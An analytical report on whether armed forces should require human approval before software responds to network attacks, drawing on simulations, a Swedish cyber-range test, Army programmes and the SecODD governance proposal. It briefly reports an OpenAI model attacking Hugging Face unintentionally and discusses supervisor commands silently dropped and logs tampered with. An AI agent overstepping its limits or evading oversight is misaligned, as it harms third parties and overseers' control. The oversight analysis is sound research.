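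The defender gains 10 points for each step on which both targets are safe, and loses 800 if the attacker takes either one, which ends the game. It also loses 30 points for resetting one of the computers on the way to the targets, and 50 for resetting everything. Each computer has a sensor that reports "good" or "bad" and is sometimes wrong.

The planning software keeps a probability for each possible state of the network and updates it after every sensor report. It simulates possible outcomes of each response and chooses the one with the highest expected score. This extends the expected-cost rule to a series of decisions in which waiting for another report is an option.

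Waiting is useful because responding to false alarms loses points. In one version of the example, each of the four sensors has a false positive rate of 10 per cent, so on a clean network at least one would report "bad" in about 34 per cent of steps. A defender who reset everything each time would lose about 17 points a step and earn 10, a net loss even if no attacker ever came. The best policy waits longer before resetting, but it must also allow for the possibility that a run of apparent false alarms hides a real intruder.

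The planner's success also depends on which responses it is allowed to use. In a second example, an attacker steals a user's password and moves to a file server. If the planner can only restore the server, the attacker can return with the same password. When Booker and Musman let the planner disable accounts, it blocks the attacker completely. They note that this is the better choice as long as the drawbacks of disabling an account are not too great.

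Explicit costs have an advantage over a learned reward for armed forces because staff can read them and change them when a unit goes into battle. The planner will use the new values in its next decision, whereas engineers would normally have to retrain an agent that had learned from the old penalties. However, some of the best policies for this tiny network had more than 100,000 decision points, so a commander could check the costs but not what the software would do.

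The planner also needs estimates of how the attacker behaves and how often each sensor is wrong. Booker and Musman assume that sensor errors are independent, so the planner might treat a software update that set off many sensors as overwhelming evidence of an attack. Their examples test the calculation method and were not field trials.

### False alarms in simulation and on a test network

The fourth CAGE challenge includes false alarms and missed intrusions, which makes it more realistic than a simulator in which every warning is correct. The agents respond to many computers that need no response. By its designers' measure, only 45.6 per cent of KEEP's restorations were correct. Each restoration directly takes one point off the agents' score, and users may also lose work.

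Simulated false alarms are also simpler than real ones. Most of the benign triggers in the Illinois records came from only two sources, and a simulator that adds errors at random gives an agent no practice at recognising such patterns.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) report a more realistic test in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained agents in simulation and then moved them to a network of 37 virtual machines on a cyber range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency runs for exercises. The machines ran Windows or Linux, real detection software raised the alerts, and simulated staff sent emails and opened files. An automated attacker worked for two hours, and the defender could respond by shutting machines down or blocking their traffic to other parts of the network.

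The researchers first ran the network without an attacker to measure false alarms. With simulated staff present, the software had a 3.3 per cent chance of raising a false alert in every 30-second step for each type of attack activity it looked for, or about eight false alerts per type in two hours. Without the staff, the chance was 1.7 per cent.

Each defender received penalties for computers the attacker controlled and for computers the defender disconnected. The table gives average penalties with simulated staff present, so lower figures are better. The "exploratory" attacker roamed widely, while the "guided" one took the fastest route to a payroll server.

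| Defender | Exploratory: total cost | Exploratory: disruption by defender | Guided: total cost | Guided: disruption by defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Simple rule: respond to every alert | 12,157 | 10,107 | 9,525 | 8,046 |
| Agent trained without false alarms | 14,270 | 12,456 | 13,205 | 11,770 |
| Agent trained with 1% errors | 8,597 | 5,565 | 5,812 | 4,157 |
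| Human operators | 2,875 | 1,069 | 2,956 | 815 |

The agent trained without false alarms did worse than the simple rule against both attackers. It stopped attacks well but disconnected far too many machines. The other agent, trained with 1 per cent false positives and 1 per cent missed attack steps, disconnected far fewer. Training with false alarms seems to be essential, and using the higher rates measured on the range might have helped further.

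Against the guided attacker, even the better agent led to twice the losses of doing nothing. On these figures, the damage from the attack would have to be about 3.4 times as serious before the agent was worth using. The scenario gave high priority to keeping machines available, as many military users would, and the guided attacker took over few valuable machines. Against the exploratory attacker, the same agent was clearly better than no defence.

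The human operators disrupted the network only about a fifth as much as the better agent did. However, there were only five operators, and they knew an attack was likely during their two hours. The prevalence effect and long quiet shifts could reduce this advantage on a working network. Nyberg and colleagues still describe their agents as far from practical for a real organisation because they are sensitive to false alerts.

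Several mishaps on the range would not have occurred in a typical simulation. The first version of the command that blocked a machine's traffic also blocked its alerts, so the defender received no warning of anything that happened there. Simulated staff switched machines back on after the defender shut them down, until the researchers stopped them from doing so. Some commands failed because a queue was full, but the defending software treated them as successful. Armed forces would need to find faults like these before giving software control of a live network.

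### What Britain has demonstrated

The Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme ran from March 2022 to March 2025, funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The engineering company Frazer-Nash led the research and summarised it in *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025). The programme tested several kinds of trained agent and, in what Frazer-Nash calls a world first, demonstrated autonomous defence on a representative military industrial control system (computers that run physical machinery).

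The programme also built prototypes in which people and agents worked together, and military users evaluated them at different levels of autonomy. Frazer-Nash says that the work produced evidence of feasibility and identified challenges for operational use, but does not claim readiness for service. It gives no figures for attacks stopped, attacks missed or unnecessary responses.

As a next step, Dudman and Bull propose connecting their agent to a real intrusion detector on a test network and having the agent advise operators before it acts alone. Researchers could then compare its recommendations with the operators' decisions without risking an outage.

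### What the United States has put to work, requested and announced

The US Army has let AI agents work on its live network. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen staff, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Its first agents had narrow roles such as data engineering. By October, the task force had planned a complete cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts.

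Staff train each agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, before letting it into the Army's part of the military network. People check its work and retrain it before it moves to the next task. The command intends to loosen the agents' limits gradually. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said none of the agents "have strayed to this point".

Eubank's statement is encouraging about control of the agents but provides little evidence of their accuracy. An agent could stay within its limits and still dismiss a real attack or recommend disconnecting the wrong server. It is also unclear from the public descriptions how many agents carry out responses and how many only analyse data for people.

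Project Griffin is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the Army asked companies for AI agents that would read data from its many sensors and take defensive action. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) reports that the agents must distinguish real threats from false positives and automatically keep a complete record of every action. Administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds for different levels of response.

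The Army also wants a kill switch that stops pending autonomous actions within seconds, and an undo function that reverses commands the agents have already sent to security tools. SC Media lists firewall changes and software patching among these actions. If a false alarm led an agent to change a firewall and cut off a unit, undoing the change would restore the connection, but the unit would still have gone without messages it needed in the meantime.

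Such controls also need testing. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple program to supervise the agents in the CAGE simulator and order them to restore compromised computers. Only 60.5 per cent of its orders to the KEEP agent took effect, and 35.8 per cent of those to the H-MARL Expert agent. The simulator discarded most of the others without an error message because the agent was still carrying out an earlier action. This was a feature of one simulator, but any system that accepts a command without confirming that it has worked could mislead a human supervisor in the same way.

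Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that Griffin's agents would respond alongside a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Another Army official, Wayne Sok, worried that vulnerable agents would give attackers a new way in. An OpenAI model had recently attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone intending it, and Sok called the incident a "reality check".

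More than 100 companies applied. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). The awards show that the Army is paying for development, not that either company's agents meet the requirements. The requirements reported so far include no maximum rate for false alarms or missed intrusions.

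An older Army tool, Panoptic Junction, uses artificial intelligence to identify possible threats. Pugh said it does "a really good job" of this, but gave no recall or false positive rate. He was also talking about detection, so his praise does not show that software could safely act on the tool's alerts.

Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* that Cyber Command raised its budget request for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027. According to the budget documents, the command needs AI to find malicious activity and respond faster than people can alone. A command official told Matishak that everyone was "doing their own 'home brew' thing". If each group also measures errors in its own way, the command will struggle to compare their results.

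### Error rates in live use

None of these American, British and Swedish programmes has published error rates for automated response on a live military network. The US military's pre-approved actions against malware are the most established form of automated response described here, but the department's public manual does not report how often they are applied to harmless files. The best measurements come from the Swedish range, where the network, its staff and the attacker were all artificial.

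The Army could get the missing figures from the record of actions that Project Griffin requires. It could count how many automated actions its staff reversed and measure how long each one interrupted service. Staff would reverse only the mistakes they noticed, so analysts would also need to examine a random sample of the actions that nobody reversed. Measuring missed intrusions would still require planted attacks, because an agent that took no action might leave nothing in the record.

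## The case for and against human approval of automated responses

Before armed forces let software respond to attacks on live networks, they must decide which responses need human approval. They cannot decide this by measurement alone, because there are no published error rates from live use. The decision depends largely on how quickly attacks do harm and whether a person would catch the software's mistakes.

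### Why a person should approve

A human approver may know that suspicious-looking activity is planned. In *SecODD*, a South Korean proposal for governing automated cyber defence, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) imagine staff moving files on an important server as part of an approved migration. Detection software notices mass renaming of the files, which ransomware often does when it encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. The detection software isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account that the service runs under, which cuts customers off. Someone who knew about the migration would have refused to approve this response. In a military setting, the planned activity might be an exercise or a headquarters copying its data before it moves.

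The approver can help only if somebody has told them about the plan. The SOC in Illinois, for example, did not know about some of the legitimate scanners on its network. Software could also check a calendar of planned changes, and Kang and colleagues would not let it isolate anything by itself when that information is missing or out of date. But some military plans are too secret for a calendar that many programs can read, and an approver who can telephone the operations staff may learn about them when a detector cannot.

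Someone must also answer for a response that disrupts a commander's systems, and if a person approves each response, investigators know whom to ask about it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on artificial intelligence in national security, holds commanders accountable for the technology's lawful use "at every level of command".

However, commanders already answer for standing orders that others carry out, and they could answer in the same way for the limits they set on software. Approval may even misplace responsibility, if a junior analyst takes the blame for a shutdown they had a minute to judge. Kang and colleagues would instead record each party's role, authority and duties, and the evidence each must keep. After the mistaken isolation, investigators would ask whether the defender had given the software an accurate schedule and whether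 the supplier had tested its detector well enough. This seems a better basis for accountability than a single click of approval, provided commanders can really change the limits they answer for.

An opponent might set off a defender's automatic responses on purpose. Suppose software locked any account with 50 failed logins, far fewer than the 286 against the account daryl. Anyone with a list of officers' usernames could lock out a whole headquarters without knowing any passwords. A person might notice that logins were failing on many accounts at once and choose a different response.

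But a flood of false attacks would overwhelm a human approver too. Designers can limit what an opponent gains by choosing responses such as blocking only the source of the suspicious logins, slowing repeated attempts or asking users for further proof of identity. Kang and colleagues list these options and also warn that attackers may target the software's logs and safety controls. An approver who relied on the same logs could be deceived as easily as the software.

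Software can also repeat a mistake faster than anyone can stop it. In another invented case from Kang and colleagues, users log in with temporary codes that work only if two clocks agree. Maintenance leaves one clock wrong, so many codes fail at once. The software misclassifies the failures as an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the organisation. A person approving the revocations one by one would probably stop after a few.

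The danger of repeated errors is a stronger argument for limiting the scope of each automated action than for having a person approve it. A cap on how many accounts the software can lock in an hour would limit the damage more dependably than human approval. Approval would not help much if the software asked once for permission to revoke everybody's credentials and a hurried analyst agreed. Booker and Musman point out that people's own "knee-jerk reactions" can do more harm than the attack.

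### Why approval may come too late

Booker and Musman argue that some attacks move too fast for a person to approve each response. Recent figures from security companies support this for criminal attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer to another on the same network, a measure known as "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. In *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, Salivio (2026) reports that criminals were 65 per cent faster than the year before, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of the first access.

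Mandiant, Google's security company, reports an even shorter time. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware while breaking in. The 22 seconds are therefore not the time it takes to do damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that hand-offs appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025.

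The best reply to the speed argument is that spies, who worry armed forces more than most criminals do, are often slow. In Mandiant's cases, the median time to discover an intruder rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-term espionage and North Koreans who had obtained jobs as IT workers. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* puts the median for espionage cases at 122 days. After four months, another ten minutes for approval would rarely matter. But a group such as Volt Typhoon might wait for months and then disable a supply system in seconds when a war begins.

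CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell fast incident response, and their figures come mainly from civilian customers. The figures show that some attacks move too fast for a human to approve a response in time, but they don't measure what share of attacks on armed forces would be that fast.

Attackers may gain a further advantage by giving their software more freedom. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and found that offensive agents were more autonomous than defensive ones, which often need human approval. The defenders' caution may be justified, because they have to keep their servers working, whereas an attacker may not care if an agent crashes one.

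Approval can also become a formality. An analyst who received 300 approval requests in an eight-hour shift would have 96 seconds for each, without breaks. The experiments on automation bias make it plausible that the analyst would stop checking after many sensible requests. The obvious remedy is to require approval only for consequential actions. Kang and colleagues also insist that "a dashboard is not oversight", and would show the approver which computers an action affects, how uncertain the software is, what the action would do and whether staff can undo it. Nobody has tested whether their design keeps approvers attentive.

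Even attentive people misjudge alerts, and Booker and Musman doubt that someone in a hurry could work out the best response even on their four-computer network. However, in the most realistic comparison so far, on the Swedish test network, human operators caused far less disruption than the better trained agent and kept total losses lower. Newer agents may do better, but a military user would need a comparable test before assuming that they do.

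Waiting for approval is itself a choice, with its own risks. Booker and Musman's planner compares waiting with every other response, and the delay while a person considers a request should be judged the same way. But waiting is sometimes the planner's best choice, and an immediate response may warn an intruder whom investigators want to trace.

### What waiting ten minutes costs

The invented harm figures for the brigade can show when it is worth waiting for human approval. In one example, software flags a staff officer's account as possibly in use by an intruder, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the alert is right. Locking the account would do 500 units of harm to the brigade's work, while an intruder who succeeded would do 10,000.

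If the software acts at once, it locks the account whether or not the alert is true. It stops any real intruder, and the loss is 500 units. If it waits ten minutes for a person who always judges correctly, the brigade avoids the 500 units after a false alarm. After a true alert, staff still lock the account, and the intruder may already have succeeded. Let p be the chance that the alert is true, c the harm from locking the account, H the harm from a successful intruder and q the chance that a real intruder succeeds during the wait:

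loss from acting at once = c

expected loss from waiting = p × (c + q × H)

With the brigade's figures, waiting for human approval and responding automatically are equally good when q, the share of real intruders who would succeed within ten minutes, is 20 per cent. Waiting is better when q is lower.

CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes gives a possible value for q. Suppose an intruder is equally likely to break out in any minute, and that breaking out makes the full damage unavoidable. The chance of a breakout within ten minutes is then 1 − e^(−10/29), or about 29 per cent. The expected loss from waiting is about 680 units, so the software should act at once. Both assumptions are rough, and the second is pessimistic, because reaching another computer is not yet theft or sabotage.

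The next table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the fourth row, which keeps the two-minute approval from the third row and adds mistakes by the approver.

| Case | Loss from acting at once | Loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 500 | 680 | Act at once |
| Chance of attack is 10%, not 20% | 500 | 340 | Wait |
| Approval takes two minutes | 500 | 230 | Wait |
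| Two minutes, but the approver refuses one real case in five | 500 | 590 | Act at once |
| Intruder is a spy who does harm evenly over 122 days | 500 | 100 | Wait |
| Response cuts off the command system (9,000 units) | 9,000 | 2,380 | Wait |
| Staff undo a mistaken lock within ten minutes (50 units) | 140 | 680 | Act at once |

In this example, waiting for approval is better if an answer comes within about six and a half minutes and the approver makes no mistakes. A queue can easily make the wait longer than that. If ten requests arrived together and one analyst spent two minutes on each, the last would wait 20 minutes, and its expected loss would be about 1,100 units. A brigade could therefore gain more from a second approver on duty than from a slightly better detector.

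The approver's accuracy matters as much. In the Moosmann exercise, analysts failed to give the right answer in 5 of 24 decisions about real attacks, close to the table's rate of one in five. An error rate this high is enough to reverse the benefit of a quick approval, because an intruder the approver lets through does the full 10,000 units of harm.

The last row of the table describes software that locks the account first and requests human approval afterwards. This policy does well because a false alarm locks the officer out for only ten minutes. Against the patient spy, however, it loses 140 units, compared with 100 for waiting. The case for acting first also fails if the officer needs the account during those ten minutes to warn a unit under fire.

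### Approval that depends on the action

Most practical proposals require human approval for only some actions. Kang and colleagues divide automated defence into three levels according to how much harm an action does and whether staff can reverse it.

| Level | What the software may do | Example | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Recommend a response, which a person must approve | A prepared response waits for an analyst's agreement | Ordinary rules for AI systems |
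| Reversible | Act alone if staff can undo the action within a set time | Isolate one computer for a few minutes | Risk assessment, logs, human override and a rehearsed way to undo the action |
| High-impact | Act under authority that people have given in advance, with a compulsory review afterwards | Freeze the account behind a critical service | All of the above, plus formal authorisation and independent testing |

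The top level is less automatic than its description suggests, because Kang and colleagues also require two people to approve high-impact actions that affect login systems or services used by customers.

This division fits the waiting-time example well, where being able to undo a mistake quickly made immediate action much more attractive. But reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. Staff can reconnect a radio in seconds, but they cannot deliver on time a warning that was due during the outage. The levels must therefore depend on what a unit is doing. Isolating a logistics server might be reversible in barracks but high-impact during a resupply under fire.

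Another option is to let the software act while a supervisor watches and can stop it. The White House memorandum calls for "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor can provide this without approving each action. Project Griffin's planned kill switch and undo function would let the Army's supervisors take such corrective action.

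Locking an account takes less than a second, so a supervisor can only undo a lock, not prevent it. A short delay would give them a chance to object. If the software announced each lock and went ahead after one minute unless somebody stopped it, about 3 per cent of real intruders in the brigade's example would succeed first. A supervisor who stopped half the mistaken locks and none of the correct ones would reduce the expected loss to about 370 units, less than either acting at once or waiting ten minutes. This arrangement is also safer than ordinary approval against fast attacks, because the software still responds if the supervisor is asleep, though it would then go ahead with mistaken locks too.

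Commanders can also approve automated responses in advance for defined conditions. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Baldoni (2026) argues that governments should do this because a defensive agent may have to block connections, revoke credentials or isolate systems almost instantly. He wants the permitted actions to be narrow and reversible, and public authorities to take over when containing an attack requires more. The Defense Department's pre-approved actions against malware already follow this approach for one well-defined threat.

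Authorising automated responses in advance removes the delay of human approval, but the person granting the authority cannot foresee every situation. A commander who allows software to isolate servers on Monday may not expect one of them to be used to direct medical evacuations on Thursday. An expiry date would help, as would a rule suspending the authority when a unit's mission changes.

### The SecODD proposal

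In the October 2026 SecODD proposal, Kang and colleagues borrow the term "operational design domain" from the rules for self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as motorways in daylight. They would authorise automated defence only when the system's actions are bounded, interruptible and recoverable, and when investigators could later reconstruct what happened.

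The boundary has four parts: the asset, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the response. In one example for a company, software may isolate a test computer during normal operations but not withdraw credentials across the whole organisation. It must go back to only giving advice when it lacks current information about maintenance, and it needs explicit authorisation in advance where sensitive personal data or trade secrets are involved. The boundary can widen temporarily. For example, the software might be allowed to isolate a server that is normally off limits if there is strong evidence of ransomware and a recent check has shown that the software itself is sound.

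For an action to be interruptible, a qualified person must be able to override the software within a set time. According to Kang and colleagues, auditors can estimate the probability of a timely override from drills and response logs. An organisation passes the test if 95 per cent of overrides arrive within the limit. A supervisor must also have at least two independent ways to halt the software, so that the supervisor keeps control if an attacker blocks one.

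Staff must also rehearse the recovery. If they cannot restore service within the planned time, the software loses its authority to act until they fix the problem and test again. At least 95 per cent of the required records must be available after an incident, including the versions of the model and the instructions that produced the action. For high-impact actions, Kang and colleagues recommend sending the records through a one-way channel, so that neither the agent nor an intruder controlling it can rewrite them.

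They combine three of the tests in a score for how much responsibility falls on the organisation that used the software:

L = α × (action outside the boundary) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (safeguards failed)

P is the probability of a timely override. Each of the other bracketed terms is 1 if true and 0 if false, and policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. Suppose all the weights are 1. In the file migration, the action was outside the boundary but the other safeguards worked. If P was 0.9, the score is 1.1. In the wrong clock case, people heard about the mass revocation only after it had happened. They had no chance to intervene, so the score is at least 2.

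The score can help investigators find out which control failed, but it is a poor measure of harm because locking out one clerk could receive the same score as locking out a headquarters. The proposal also requires independent testing but sets no maximum rate of false alarms, so an agent could meet every numerical threshold and still isolate healthy computers several times a day, as long as staff could restore them promptly.

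In the migration case, customers lost their service even though the software had good logs, timely human override and a working way to undo its action. The remedies that Kang and colleagues suggest might have prevented this, especially requiring two independent signs of ransomware before isolation. However, they have applied SecODD only to invented cases, not to a working SOC. Armed forces would also have to write their own boundaries, because software barred from every critical system could not act where an attack could do the most harm in the least time.

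### What Army commanders have said

In May 2023 Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, then head of US Army Cyber Command, compared automated networks to aircraft. "We fly planes on autopilot, we land on autopilot," she told a conference. "This is not scary to run a network in an automated way" (Demarest, 2023, *US cyber leaders look to AI to augment network activities*).

The comparison is helpful up to a point. Pilots trust an autopilot because engineers have tested it thoroughly in known conditions and because they can take over. But a hostile state can study defensive software and look for conditions in which it fails, a problem that bad weather does not pose for an autopilot. Barrett was also speaking broadly about managing complex networks and finding intruders sooner, and did not specifically argue that software should disconnect a commander's systems without approval.

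Her position is therefore closer than it first appears to that of the present commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank. In October 2026 Eubank said, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop", as Ceder reported. Military staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. The board thus grants authority in advance, one task at a time, and can base its decisions on what staff have seen an agent do.

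Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. That is a strong reason to use agents for analysis, but it matters less in deciding whether to require human approval, because a ten-minute check adds little to two days of work. Eubank did not say how low an agent's error rate must be before the board lets it work alone.

### Rules for a force's own networks

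The best-known American rule on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, does not cover automated cyber defence. The original version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), excluded autonomous systems for cyberspace operations, and the 2023 revision also excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". An official said in 2023 that other policies covered them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service (2026) described the exclusion as still in force in March 2026.

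The exclusion could change. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 exclusion is the latest known rule. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the update should cover software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. It is unclear whether that change would cover a defensive agent, which might cut off a soldier's radio and cause a death without ever selecting a target.

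Applying the directive to cyberspace would not necessarily require human approval either. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, which is looser than requiring them to approve each shot.

Other parts of the June memorandum may matter more for network defence. It ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, and standard methods for testing such AI within 120 days. It also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or to alter it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Without this requirement, a military that relied on a supplier's agent to respond to attacks would face an outage whenever the supplier withdrew it.

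The US Defense Department's cybersecurity manual requires automated, pre-approved actions against malware on the department's own networks, so US policy does not demand a person's approval for every response. The manual reserves official incident reports for the department's own organisations, but it does not give a general rule on which other responses need a person's approval.

Allied policies use similarly broad terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, quotes Britain's requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and a related policy of "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. These policies cover military AI in general and do not specify how many seconds a supervisor should have to stop defensive software. A British or NATO commander could reasonably satisfy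 them by setting strict limits on the software and reviewing its actions.

### Actions that reach other people's systems

Much of the case for fast automatic response concerns a defender's own network, where closing an account or cutting a connection can stop an intruder. Breaking into the computer the attack seems to come from is different, because it may belong to a hospital or a friendly government whose systems the attacker has taken over. The teenagers in the 1998 case relayed their attacks through machines in several countries, and a detector would have detected only the last machine.

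Baldoni would let a defensive agent act within limits that a government has set in advance, but would require government authorisation before it enters the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country. He cites a White House memorandum of August 2026 that will allow vetted American companies to carry out specified online surveillance of foreign criminal organisations, with written government approval for every operation. The memorandum does not cover military defence, but it is a case where the government chose to require approval of each operation when mistakes could affect people abroad.

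International law adds a reason for caution. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state may take countermeasures only against the state that wronged it. A government that misidentifies the attacker may therefore break international law itself, even if it acted in good faith. International lawyers also disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without damaging it violates the other country's sovereignty. Software can't resolve that legal question in the seconds after an alert, and its evidence about who is responsible will usually be weak.

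The speed argument is also weaker for these actions. A defender that blocks hostile traffic at the edge of its own network gains time to identify the attacker and ask for permission to go further. One exception is an attack that overwhelms the connection before the traffic reaches the defender's equipment, but even then the companies that carry the traffic may be able to block it on their own systems. Baldoni similarly argues that the company hosting a hostile AI agent may be able to suspend it without anyone entering a foreign network.

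The boundary is less clear on shared systems. A force that isolates its own server at one base can disrupt an ally or contractor that relies on the server. On the US military's network, one commander's defensive action may even disrupt another American unit. Ownership alone is therefore a poor test of whether software may act without approval. The people who set the software's limits also need to know who else uses a system and agree with those users in advance on when it may be cut off.
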